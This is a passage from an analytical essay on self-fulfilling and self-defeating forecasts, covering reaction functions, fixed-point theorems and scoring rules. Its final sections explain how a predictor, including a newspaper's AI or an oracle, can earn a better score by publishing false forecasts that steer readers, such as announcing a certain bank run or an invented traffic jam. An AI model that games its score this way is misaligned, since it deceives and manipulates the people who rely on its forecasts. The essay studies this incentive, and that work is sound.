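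However, a forecast can be influential even if few people see it. Hudson and colleagues mention prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. Few people look at such a market, but some of them may be potential partners, and they could take a low price as a sign that something is wrong with the person. Private answers can also be influential if many people receive them. One depositor who asks an adviser in confidence has no effect on the bank, but if ten thousand depositors privately ask the same adviser, the answer affects the bank as much as a headline would.

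#### The drift model

It is also possible for a forecast to have a strong influence and for the two questions still to have the same answer. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes a reaction function of this kind, which models what Chan calls drift:

f(q) = αq + (1 − α)b.

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the announcement pulls the probability towards the announced value. In Chan's example, people who expect high inflation buy goods before their money loses value, which pushes prices up.

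Suppose that the baseline probability of high inflation is 0.3 and α is 0.6. An announcement of 0.7 raises the probability to 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and an announcement of 0.1 lowers it to 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. An announcement of 0.3 leaves it at 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.3. In general, f(q) − q = (1 − α)(b − q), which is zero only if q = b, as long as α is less than 1. The baseline is then the only self-consistent answer. (If α is 1, every announcement comes true.)

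The bank's reaction function, 0.05 + 0.6q, has the same slope of 0.6, yet announcing its baseline makes the baseline wrong because depositors who hear no forecast behave as if failure were impossible. A forecast of 0.05 is therefore bad news to them, whereas depositors who already expected 0.05 would not have reacted. More generally, suppose that the probability of the event depends only on people's beliefs, and equals c + αx if they believe its probability is x. If they already expect the baseline b without a forecast, then b = c + αb, so c = (1 − α)b. Substituting this for c gives the drift formula.

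Drift is therefore a hard condition to meet. The baseline still holds after publication because the forecast tells the public nothing new, but people usually consult a predictor because they don't know the answer. The forecast can still be useful to an outsider, such as a foreign company that wants to know whether to expect inflation and is too small to affect it.

#### The reversion model

Chan's other reaction function is for cases in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. If a forecaster announces that a candidate is almost sure to win, some of her supporters may stay at home, and the race becomes closer. Chan calls this reversion and writes it as

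f(q) = 0.5w + (1 − w)b, where w = 4(q − 0.5)².

The weight w is 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and rises to 1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. If the forecaster announces the baseline b, the gap is −4(b − 0.5)³. It is tiny in a close race, where a baseline of 0.6 becomes 0.596 after publication. But a baseline of 0.8 becomes 0.692 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.644, so the stronger of these two favourites is less likely to win once the forecast is published.

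For the baseline of 0.8, the self-consistent answer is about 0.73. The two questions have the same answer only if the baseline is 0.5. In that case, the formula gives 0.5 for any announced forecast, so the forecast has no influence.

Chan counts any report other than the baseline as manipulation by the forecaster, but recognises that a forecaster can't avoid changing the probability if every possible report changes it. In the reversion model, reporting the honest baseline also changes the probability.

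### Taking the old world for the new one

Góis and colleagues discuss publishing a snapshot of reality before the prediction, to avoid choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts. They warn that people may mistake the snapshot for a prediction of what will happen after they have read it. The hospital manager who opened the ward on reading 0.8 made this mistake.

Misreading forecasts over several years can also damage trust in them. Góis and colleagues study groups in which each member must guess what the others will do, using either a public prediction or private expectations. After each round, members use Bayes' rule to give more trust to whichever was closer to what happened. Applying the same rule to the outbreak shows the harm that misreading could do.

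Suppose the agency announces 0.8 every winter and residents take this as the risk they face. The alternative they consider is that the risk is always 0.5. A winter without an outbreak has a probability of 0.2 if the agency is right and 0.5 if the alternative is, so each one multiplies the odds that the agency is right by 0.4. If residents start out 95% confident in the agency, three quiet winters in a row reduce their confidence to 55%. If their precautions shrink in proportion to their confidence, the risk after an announcement of 0.8 rises from 0.34 to 0.54. Residents lost confidence even though every announcement correctly answered the counterfactual question, because they judged it as a forecast of the risk after the announcement.

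Clearly labelling the number as the risk if nobody had read it helps the hospital manager, but it may also change the reaction function. Residents who understand that 0.8 is the risk without a response may assume that everyone else is now taking precautions and decide not to bother. If the label halved the response, the risk after publication would be 0.56. Góis and colleagues say that giving people several scenarios for different responses is more transparent, but that the public may ignore a message that is too complex.

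### Judging a warning that worked

People who assess a forecaster face a similar confusion. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, begins with the biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants believed him and repented, and the city survived, which made the prophecy false. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok draws the general lesson that a prophet whom people believe beforehand gets less credit afterwards. A critic of his work had called the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer exaggerated, since the disaster never came. Tabarrok answers that it never came partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of the chemicals responsible.

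Scoring the forecasts in the ordinary way repeats the critic's mistake. If the agency publishes 0.8 and the risk falls to 0.32, its expected Brier penalty is about 0.45. A rival who waits for the announcement and then privately records 0.32 has an expected penalty of about 0.22. The rival looks like the better forecaster, but 0.32 is right only because residents believed the agency.

Scepticism about one forecast may carry over to the next emergency. Van Basshuysen and colleagues conjecture that scepticism about the Imperial College projections may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to order a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when its scientific advisers were calling for one, though a government has many other reasons to avoid a lockdown. Levmore describes the same problem for a teacher who warns a student that she will fail. If the student studies harder and passes, others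 may take the next warning less seriously, so the teacher may prefer to say nothing.

Levmore concludes that a prediction can validate a forecaster's skill only if people ignored it or never heard it, or if the event would have happened regardless. A proper test would therefore need many predictions, all kept secret. It would also have to ensure that the forecaster hadn't given different audiences different predictions to point later to the ones that came true. Random erasures meet these conditions, but each one withholds a warning that might have prevented an outbreak.

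Nobody can verify what would have happened if people hadn't believed a forecast, so Harel looks at how a theory performed before people began to believe it, which anyone with the data can check. Harel therefore calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true at first and became false because of how people acted once they believed them. In the standard example, an economist's theory correctly predicts the price of wheat until it is published. Farmers then read that there will be a glut and plant less wheat, so the price ends up higher than predicted.

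A forecaster whose alarms never come true can always claim that people acted on them and prevented the harm. This test can also check that claim, which loses its support if the forecaster's predictions were just as wrong when nobody believed them.

However, the test needs a track record from a period when the predictions had no influence. The theory that predicts an asteroid's path has one, but a model of a new disease may not, because people begin to react to the model as soon as it exists. Conditions can also change between that period and the later one, when the predictions do have influence. And Harel's definition still requires that people's reaction was enough to make the later predictions false. Establishing this requires a claim about what the reaction caused, so the definition still partly depends on the unverifiable comparison it was meant to replace.

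Another possibility is to compare the outcome with what happened in places that had no warning. Levmore gives the example of a politician who promises that more police will reduce crime. Voters can check this against neighbouring districts that did not hire more. The comparison is imperfect because criminals may move next door and the neighbours may later change their own policing. It would be worse for an outbreak, since both infections and news of the warning spread beyond the city.

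If a model projected outcomes for several policies, one can compare its projection for the policy that the government adopted with what happened. Van Basshuysen and colleagues caution that this requires separating the effects of the policy from those of everything else that changed at the time. The comparison also leaves the most alarming projection, the one for no measures, untested. Boeken and colleagues make the same distinction formally, noting that a set of forecasts can be correct for every action that people might still take after reading it, but wrong for the actions that the forecasts themselves rule out. Data on what happened can reveal only errors in the forecasts for actions that people might still take.

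Van Basshuysen and colleagues also propose that a model can succeed by changing the course of an epidemic for the better, whether or not it predicts that course. By this standard a warning like Jonah's rightly counts as a success, but it would be dangerous as the only standard. In the outbreak example, an honest announcement of 0.8 lowers the risk to 0.32, while a false announcement of 1 lowers it to 0.2. An agency judged only on preventing outbreaks would do best to announce every winter that an outbreak was certain, for as long as people believed it.

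## Is there always an answer that stays true once it is read?

The self-referential question makes clear which world a forecast describes, but the equation f(q) = q may have no solution. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about how often it has one.

### From Morgenstern to the theorem of 1954

Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), held that this problem affects forecasts of social events but not natural ones. He compared it to Sherlock Holmes's contest with Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can foresee this and wait at the earlier station, which makes Dover safe again, and so on without end. A forecaster who corrects each forecast for the public's reaction to it seems to face the same regress.

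In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued that a correct public forecast can still exist. We can know that some number q satisfies f(q) = q without following the corrections one by one, provided the quantity has a lower and an upper bound and f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani thought both conditions normally hold.

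In the same year the economist Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek's work, applied the argument to elections. He considered two ways voters might react to a published poll. In a bandwagon effect, some voters switch to the candidate who is ahead, and in an underdog effect, they switch to the one who is behind.

An invented example shows what Simon's argument implies. Suppose that candidate A would get 52% of the vote with no published forecast, or with a forecast of an even split. Voters favour the underdog, so each percentage point above 50% in the forecast lowers A's share by 1.5 points. This rule holds for forecasts between 40% and 60%, and the reaction is flat outside that range. If a pollster publishes 52%, A's share falls by 3 points to 49% and A loses, so the forecast is wrong about the winner. But if the pollster publishes 50.8%, A's share falls by 1.2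 points to exactly 50.8%, and the forecast is correct.

The pollster wouldn't find 50.8% by repeatedly correcting the first forecast, because the corrections run 49%, 53.5%, 46.75% and move further from it each time. So Morgenstern's regress is real, but it doesn't show that no correct forecast exists.

If a bandwagon effect adds half a point to A's result for each point of forecast above 50%, then A gets 53% when the published forecast is 52%. The self-consistent forecast is 54%.

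### The proof

Let f be a continuous reaction function that gives a probability f(q) between 0 and 1 for every forecast q between 0 and 1. Define the error of a forecast as

d(q) = f(q) − q.

At q = 0 the error d(q) is f(0), which can't be negative. At q = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which can't be positive. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function can't get from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere. So d(q) = 0 for some q, which means that f(q) = q.

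Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square, the outcome runs up the side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. A line showing how the outcome reacts to the forecast must touch the diagonal if it can be drawn from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, whatever the direction or strength of the reaction.

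Forecasts often contain several numbers, such as the vote shares of three candidates or the prices of ten goods. For these, Grunberg and Modigliani's argument needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which applies to any non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Every continuous function from such a set to itself maps at least one point to itself. Three vote shares that add up to 100% form a triangle, and ten prices that each have a floor and a ceiling form a ten-dimensional box, so both qualify. A ring isn't convex, because a line between two of its points can cross the hole, and a quarter turn moves every point of it.

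Neither theorem gives the location of the fixed point or rules out that there are several.

### A case with no answer

Boeken and colleagues describe a case in which no number is correct. An authority imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 1/2. Distancing is certain to prevent the cases, and without it they are certain to occur. The reaction function is then

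f(q) = 1 if q ≤ 1/2, and f(q) = 0 if q > 1/2.

After a forecast of 1/2 or less, the authority does nothing and the cases occur, so the right number would have been 1. After a forecast above 1/2, the authority acts and prevents them, so the right number would have been 0. No forecast stays true once it is read, because f is discontinuous at 1/2, where its graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

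Even a modest effect can leave no forecast correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off. Suppose the forecast is the probability that a student graduates on time, and the cut-off is 0.7. One student has a 0.65 chance without help and a 0.75 chance with it. A forecast below 0.7 gets her help, which makes her chance 0.75, while a forecast of 0.7 or above leaves her chance at 0.65. No forecast is correct, although 0.7 is wrong by only 0.05.

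If the cut-off were 0.6, a forecast of 0.65 would be correct for the same student, because she would get no help and her chance would then be 0.65. A jump in f can rule out a correct forecast only if it takes f from above the diagonal to below it.

Upward jumps never rule out a self-consistent answer, so if f never falls as q rises, there is always one, however many jumps f has. This is a simple case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which, as Heitzig notes, requires a function to be monotone rather than continuous. To prove it, let s be the smallest number that is at least as large as every forecast q with f(q) ≥ q. For each of these forecasts, f(s) ≥ f(q) ≥ q, so f(s) ≥ s. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(s)) ≥ f(s), so f(s) is itself one of these forecasts and can't be larger than s. Therefore f(s) = s.

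When f falls as q rises, it can meet the rising diagonal at most once. A self-defeating reaction therefore has at most one self-consistent answer and may have none, whereas a self-fulfilling reaction always has at least one and may have several.

A correct forecast would exist if the authority applied its rule less sharply. Suppose its probability of acting rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.45 to 1 at a forecast of 0.55. Then f is continuous, and a forecast of 0.5 is correct because the authority acts half the time at that forecast.

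### Are real reactions continuous?

Critics of the theorem accept its logic but doubt its assumptions. Harel discusses three objections to continuity.

K. E. Aubert objected in 1982 that vote shares move in steps. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. As a result, there can be no correct forecast. If a prediction of five votes or fewer gets the candidate six, and a prediction of six or more gets her five, every whole number is wrong. But the best predictions miss by a single vote, which rarely matters in a large electorate. A forecaster can also predict the candidate's probability of winning, which doesn't have to move in steps.

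Øfsti and Østerberg, also in 1982, pointed out that voters treat 42.8752% as 43%. Every forecast that rounds to the same number then has the same effect, so the reaction function is a staircase. This objection is also weak if the steps are small. Where f jumps over the diagonal, a forecast at the jump is wrong by at most the size of the jump. If readers of the outbreak forecast rounded it to whole percentages, each step would be 0.6 percentage points high, so some forecast would be correct to within 0.6 points.

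Henshel's 1995 objection is harder to answer. Henshel suspected that the theorem, though sound, might apply to nothing at all, because people's reactions can jump at particular numbers. Shops charge $39.99 because they expect sales to drop at $40, and if they are right, many customers share a threshold. Cut-offs in official rules also give many people the same threshold. The jump in readers' overall reaction would shrink as their number grew if each had a separate threshold, but it doesn't shrink if they all share one. In Boeken and colleagues' case, the outcome jumps by 1, and every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2.

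That goes too far, because a discontinuous reaction can still have a self-consistent answer, as it does for the student with the lower cut-off. Harel concludes more carefully that when the reaction is discontinuous, we have to check each case to see whether a correct forecast exists.

Economists have also found failures without such cut-offs. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a model of trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct prediction may not exist in this model unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This restriction is serious because forecasters normally want to use all their data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. The two claims are compatible, but a forecaster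 relying on them can't be sure whether a correct prediction exists in a given case.

### Can anyone know the reaction function?

A correct forecast is of little use if nobody can identify it, and a predictor can't identify it without knowing how people will react. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that if private prediction is possible, people's reactions to a public forecast can be known too. Anyone who can predict an economy in private must already know how people form their expectations and act on them, and a public forecast is one more influence on those expectations.

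The economist Bruno Frey gives a reason to doubt that there is always a forecast that stays true once it is read, and Harel develops it. People respond to forecasts creatively, and nobody can foresee an invention in detail without already having made it. The engineer who deflects Harel's asteroid is an example. Harel concludes that in such cases the reaction function can't be defined and a correct public forecast is impossible.

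This conclusion seems too strong if f describes the predictor's own beliefs. A predictor can give some probability to a successful invention without knowing how it would work, so it has a reaction function and may find a self-consistent answer, though its beliefs may be badly wrong. Harel also grants that creativity makes private prediction difficult, so the problem isn't limited to public forecasts. But an alarming forecast may prompt inventions that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

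Grunberg and Modigliani's reply also has a gap, because a good record of predicting inflation privately doesn't prove that an economist can find a self-consistent forecast. To predict privately, she only has to know how people behave with the expectations they actually have, but to find a self-consistent forecast she may also have to know how they would behave after forecasts that nobody has published.

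### People who want the forecast to fail

The theorem doesn't help when readers want to make the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this situation to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show her coin first. If she announces a probability of heads instead, her opponent can choose heads whenever the announcement is 1/2 or less and tails otherwise. The authority in Boeken and colleagues' example has the same reaction function, although it only wanted to prevent infections. In Morgenstern's story, Holmes likewise wants any prediction that Moriarty might act on to be false.

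Grunberg and Modigliani didn't think such cases mattered much in practice, but Harel is less sure. Suppose an official caps the price of wheat and predicts that farmers will still grow enough. The farmers could accept a loss for one season and grow less, so that the prediction fails and the official loses authority. The government might then raise the cap. Harel suggests this may explain some of the shortages that follow price controls, but admits it would be hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing.

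### A startup with three correct forecasts

Self-fulfilling reactions have the opposite problem. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. The reaction function is

f(q) = q − (25/36)(q − 0.1)(q − 0.8)(q − 0.9)(3q + 1).

Heitzig writes the last factor slightly differently. The function is continuous and rises from 0.05 at q = 0 to 0.95 at q = 1. The term after the first q is zero at exactly three forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of them comes true if the oracle announces it.

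The sign of that term gives the direction in which the world moves away from any other forecast.

| Forecast | Probability of success after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | higher than the forecast |
| Between 0.1 and 0.8 | lower than the forecast |
| Between 0.8 and 0.9 | higher than the forecast |
| Above 0.9 | lower than the forecast |

Near 0.1 and 0.9 the reaction moves back towards the self-consistent answer from both sides. Near 0.8 it moves away from it. The slope of f shows how fast. If q\* is a self-consistent answer and the oracle misses it by a small amount e, then

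f(q\* + e) ≈ q\* + f′(q\*) × e.

The reaction multiplies the miss by the slope. A self-consistent answer is stable if the slope there is between −1 and 1, because repeated corrections then shrink the miss. It is unstable if the slope is outside that range.

- At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49. A forecast of 0.11 leads to a probability of about 0.105, so half the miss is gone after one round.
- At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79. A forecast of 0.91 leads to about 0.908.
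- At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17. A forecast of 0.81 leads to about 0.812, and a forecast of 0.79 leads to about 0.788.

The answer 0.8 is as true as the others if the oracle announces it exactly, but it is a tipping point. If the oracle announces 0.79 and then repeatedly corrects its forecast, the forecast falls to 0.1, and if it starts at 0.81, the forecast rises to 0.9. An oracle that rounds its answers or slightly misjudges the investors therefore couldn't rely on 0.8.

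If f is continuous and its slope is below 1 everywhere, there is only one self-consistent answer, because f(q) − q always falls as q rises. The earlier outbreak and bank failure examples both satisfy this condition. There can be several self-consistent answers only if, at some forecasts, readers react so strongly that raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by at least one point, as the investors do around 0.8.

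### Finding an answer by asking repeatedly

The simplest way to look for a self-consistent answer is to iterate. The founder starts with some forecast, asks the oracle what would happen if it announced that forecast, takes the reply as the next forecast, and repeats until the number stops changing. If the announcements are only hypothetical, nobody has to read the intermediate numbers.

In Heitzig's example, the probability is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. The forecasts start there and go roughly 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.11, before settling at 0.1. The founder gets a correct forecast, but this procedure doesn't show her that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. The answer she gets depends on where she starts, so a rule for choosing the starting point is also a rule for choosing among the answers.

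Repeated asking is certain to work if there is a number k below 1 such that changing the forecast by any amount changes the outcome by at most k times that amount. Each round then shrinks the distance to the correct forecast to at most k times its previous size. In the underdog election, raising the forecast by one point near the correct forecast lowers the outcome by about 1.5 points, so repeated asking fails.

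The usual remedy is to correct each forecast only part of the way. In the stronger version of the outbreak, where the risk is 0.8 − 1.2q, the forecasts never settle if the agency fully corrects each one. If it instead averages each forecast with the risk it would cause, the forecasts run 0.8, 0.4, 0.36 and 0.364, the last of which is correct to three decimal places. Smaller steps can't find an answer if none exists. For Boeken and colleagues' authority, they only keep the forecast moving close to the jump at 1/2.

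#### Perdomo's method

Perdomo proved that a predictor can always efficiently find forecasts that are correct in a weaker sense. The proof doesn't assume that the reaction function is continuous, and the predictor doesn't need to know the function. The proof covers a predictor that makes forecasts for many people, such as the risk of heart disease for each patient in a health system. Each forecast may affect that patient's outcome in any way, but it doesn't change facts such as age and smoking history.

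The weaker requirement is that none of a chosen list of tests can detect a systematic error. Write x for the facts about a person, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. Each test c gives a weight to every combination of x and p, and the predictor passes if

| E[c(x, p)(y − p)] | ≤ ε

for a small ε. A test that gives everyone the same weight checks that the average forecast matches the average outcome. A test that gives weight only to smokers checks the same thing for smokers. The method has three steps.

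1. The predictor announces forecasts for one person after another and records the outcomes. One suitable algorithm, called K29, looks each time for a forecast at which its past errors on similar people and similar forecasts cancel out.
2. After n people, it keeps all n forecasting rules that it has used along the way.
3. For each new person, it picks one of these rules at random and announces the forecast that the rule gives.

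The first step works because algorithms of this kind keep their average error small even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so real readers can't push the error above the guaranteed limit. That limit shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. By Perdomo's formula, the error for a single test is below about 0.08 after 10,000 people, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is useful for hospitals and schools, but not for an agency that makes one outbreak forecast each winter.

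When no single forecast is correct, a predictor can still be right on average by choosing at random between forecasts. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after a higher one, so every forecast is off by 0.01. If the predictor tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it, the two errors cancel on average.

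The same trick shows how much weaker the requirement is. Suppose the predictor advising Boeken and colleagues' authority tosses a coin to choose between 0.50 and 0.51. The average forecast is 0.505 and the event happens half the time, so the forecasts look almost perfect. But the event happens every time after 0.50 and never after 0.51. In cases like this, Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests can't separate two nearly equal forecasts. A reader who knows the authority's rule can work out from each forecast whether the event will happen, so for that reader every forecast is wrong by about a half.

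### The same idea in machine learning and economics

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt extended self-consistency from single forecasts to whole predictive models. They call a model performatively stable if no other available model would better fit the data people generate in response to it. Engineers who regularly retrain a model on fresh data are in effect searching for a stable one. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this search converges if the measure of error is smooth and strongly curved, and people's behaviour doesn't change too much when the model does. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo later showed that, at least for yes-or-no events scored by squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable list of tests are also stable, even if people don't react smoothly. Economists know the idea from John Muth's theory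 of rational expectations (1961), in which people's expectations match what the economy does when people hold them. As in the drift model, publishing a forecast that everybody already believes changes nothing.

### A correct answer can describe a bad outcome

The equation f(q) = q requires only that the forecast and the outcome agree. In the startup example, a forecast of 0.1 meets this condition as well as one of 0.9, but it leaves the founder with a 90% chance of failure. Perdomo also shows that a forecast can be self-consistent on average and still be as uninformative as possible. In the example with the coin toss, forecasts near 0.5 leave the event about as uncertain as it can be, whereas announcing 0 would bring its probability down to 0.01. (Whether a predictor scored for accuracy would then prefer to announce 0 is a separate problem.)

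Boeken and colleagues likewise warn that a forecast can be correct without the outcome being desirable. Suppose that a hospital operates only on patients whose forecast chance of survival is at least 0.5, and that patients with a certain disease have a chance of 0.7 with the operation and 0.2 without it. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.2 would both come true, because the first leads to the operation and the second rules it out. If the hospital uses the lower forecast, one in five of these patients will survive, as predicted. Its records will contain no patients with the disease who had the operation, so nobody could discover from them that a forecast of 0.7 would have been just as accurate and would have saved another 50 in every 100 patients.

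## Will a predictor scored for accuracy report an answer that stays true?

A predictor scored for accuracy often won't report an answer that stays true, even if such an answer exists and the predictor knows exactly how people will react. A published forecast can change how predictable the event is, so the predictor may score better with a slightly wrong forecast that makes the event more predictable.

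### The bank and the outbreak under the Brier score

Suppose the operators publish every answer and then apply the Brier score. The expected penalty for an announcement of q is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = f(q)(1 − 2q) + q².

In the bank example, f(q) = 0.05 + 0.6q, so the expected penalty is 0.05 + 0.5q − 0.2q², which is lowest at q = 0. The table splits the penalty into the uncertainty of the event, f(q)(1 − f(q)), and the squared error of the forecast, (q − f(q))².

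| Announcement | Probability of failure | Uncertainty | Squared error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 (baseline) | 0.08 | 0.0736 | 0.0009 | 0.075 |
| 0.125 (self-consistent) | 0.125 | 0.1094 | 0 | 0.109 |

The predictor gets its best score by announcing that the bank can't fail. This is false, but it keeps depositors calm, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The only forecast that stays true after depositors read it has more than twice the penalty.

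This can happen even when depositors don't react strongly. With a baseline of 0.05, the best report is 0 for any slope between 0.1 and 0.9. If depositors are as nervous as in the earlier variant, where f(q) = 0.05 + 0.95q, the best report jumps to 1. Forecasting certain failure then causes the bank to fail, so the penalty is zero. The forecast is honest, but the bank had a 95% chance of surviving without it.

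In the outbreak example, the expected penalty is 0.8 − 2.2q + 2.2q², which is lowest at q = 0.5, so the best report happens to be the self-consistent one. If the baseline were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the self-consistent answer would be 0.375 and the best report about 0.41. Residents who read 0.41 would take a few more precautions than if they read 0.375, bringing the risk down to 0.35, further from an even chance.

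### Where the error comes from

The slope of the expected penalty shows what the predictor gains or loses by changing its report a little:

2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q).

The first term concerns accuracy and is zero at a self-consistent answer. The second is the effect of moving the event itself. If f is smooth and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms must add up to zero there. A self-consistent answer can therefore be the best report only if q = 1/2, as in the outbreak, or if f′(q) = 0, which means that readers don't respond to small changes in the forecast. (Self-consistent answers of exactly 0 or 1 are exceptions, since their penalty is zero.) Rearranging gives the size of the error:

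q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − 1/2).

The report that scores best is more extreme than the truth if the reaction is self-fulfilling, and closer to 1/2 than the truth if the reaction is self-defeating.

Chan proved a similar result, counting a report as honest if it equals the baseline. In both the drift and the reversion model, and under every strictly proper scoring rule, the baseline can be the best report only if it is 0, 1/2 or 1. In the earlier inflation example, 0.3 was both the baseline and the self-consistent answer, but the best report is 0, which lowers the probability of high inflation to 0.12. A predictor that maximises its score on published answers may thus answer neither the counterfactual nor the self-referential question.

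Chan considers adding an audit, with an expected fine that grows with the distance between the report and the baseline. A heavier fine brings the best report closer to the baseline but never all the way. Paying a fixed salary, so that the fine is the only incentive, does bring the report to the baseline. But this assumes that the chance of being caught depends on the distance from the baseline, so the auditors must already have some idea of the baseline they are asking the predictor to report. Chan also doubts that anyone could impose such a fine on an algorithm.

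### How large can the error be?

Oesterheld and colleagues studied the problem for scoring rules in general. They call a report performatively optimal if no other report has a better expected score when each report's effect on the outcome is taken into account. They measure how far such a report is from the probabilities it brings about and from the self-consistent answer.

Their first result is that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule, and any number strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that has this number as its only self-consistent answer but gives another report a better score. In the proof, readers make almost any announcement come true, so nearly every report is nearly self-consistent and the predictor can pick whichever outcome is easiest to predict. Such cases are not rare. For a smooth reaction function drawn at random, under mild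 conditions on the draw, the probability that a self-consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best report is zero.

These results don't establish how large the error is, and a predictor that is wrong by 0.001 would be good enough for most purposes. Suppose that raising the forecast by one point never moves the event's probability by more than L points. Under the Brier score, the best report is then within L/2 of the true probability. If L is below 1, that report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the self-consistent answer. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the best report is closer to the true probability, within about 0.22L. With L = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 under the Brier score and about 0.02 under the logarithmic score.

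Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors reach these limits when the reaction is linear with a slope of up to 0.5. But when readers respond weakly, an honest predictor and one that seeks the best score give similar answers. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) likewise notes that if a model changes its data only mildly, retraining settles on a model close to the best-scoring one.

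When people react strongly to a prediction, the report that scores best may not stay true. Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example has self-consistent answers at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but the formula above makes 1 the best report. The newspaper's AI would announce that a run is certain, and the probability of a run would then be 0.946. Its expected penalty would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the self-consistent reports of 0.1 and 0.9.

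### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For two outcomes it can, at a price. Recall the scoring rules of the form g(q) + (y − q)g′(q), where g is a curve that bends upwards. If the operators publish the answers, the error of the best report becomes

q − f(q) = f′(q) × g′(q)/g″(q).

Of the two functions f and g, the operators can choose only g. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, g(q) = e^(Kq), for which g′/g″ is 1/K everywhere. The error is then at most L/K, so the operators can make it as small as they like by choosing a large enough K. For the bank, K = 60 limits the error to 0.01. The best report is then 0.15, and the probability of failure after that announcement is 0.14.

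However, the rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With K = 60, the penalty for a small mistake is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A machine trained this way might predict badly wherever the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. When there are several self-consistent answers, the rule also still favors some over others.

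With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. With two outcomes, g is a curve above a line, and the designer can make it steep everywhere. With three, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and g is a surface above it with contour lines along which the height doesn't change. A predictor can misreport along a contour with almost no loss in score, and if readers react by moving the true probabilities uphill, its score improves.

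The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but for weak reactions the error it guarantees is only about 0.013 times the strength of the reaction. The simulations give a better idea of typical errors. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for an event with five possible outcomes and looked for the best report under the Brier score. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes.

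In the remaining 948 runs, the average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.100, and half the runs fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.1. The average distance from the self-consistent answer was 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent answer was far from equal chances for all five outcomes, and this mattered somewhat more than the strength of the reaction.

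However, these reactions were strong, and none of them came from data on real readers. The paper's regression line implies an average strength of about 0.56, close to the 0.6 of the bank's depositors. The simulations make it plausible that errors of several percentage points are normal when a forecast has that much influence, but they don't show how many forecasts are that influential.

### Scoring only the error

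Boeken and colleagues proved another impossibility theorem, for predictors that give a separate probability for each action readers might take. They assume that the forecast affects the event only through the choice of action, which guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Even so, an ordinary scoring rule can reward a false forecast. This can happen whenever a slightly wrong forecast of some predictable outcome scores better than an honest forecast of some less predictable one, as it does under the Brier score.

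They illustrate the motive with traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, so that all the drivers take the more predictable Route B. Nobody ever finds out that the forecast for Route A was false. In the theorem itself, even the forecast for the action that people take can be wrong. The reader in the proof is contrived, since they choose the predictable action only in response to one particular false number. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all readers, but it doesn't show that ordinary readers reward lying. (Forecasts for several actions raise further scoring problems of their own.)

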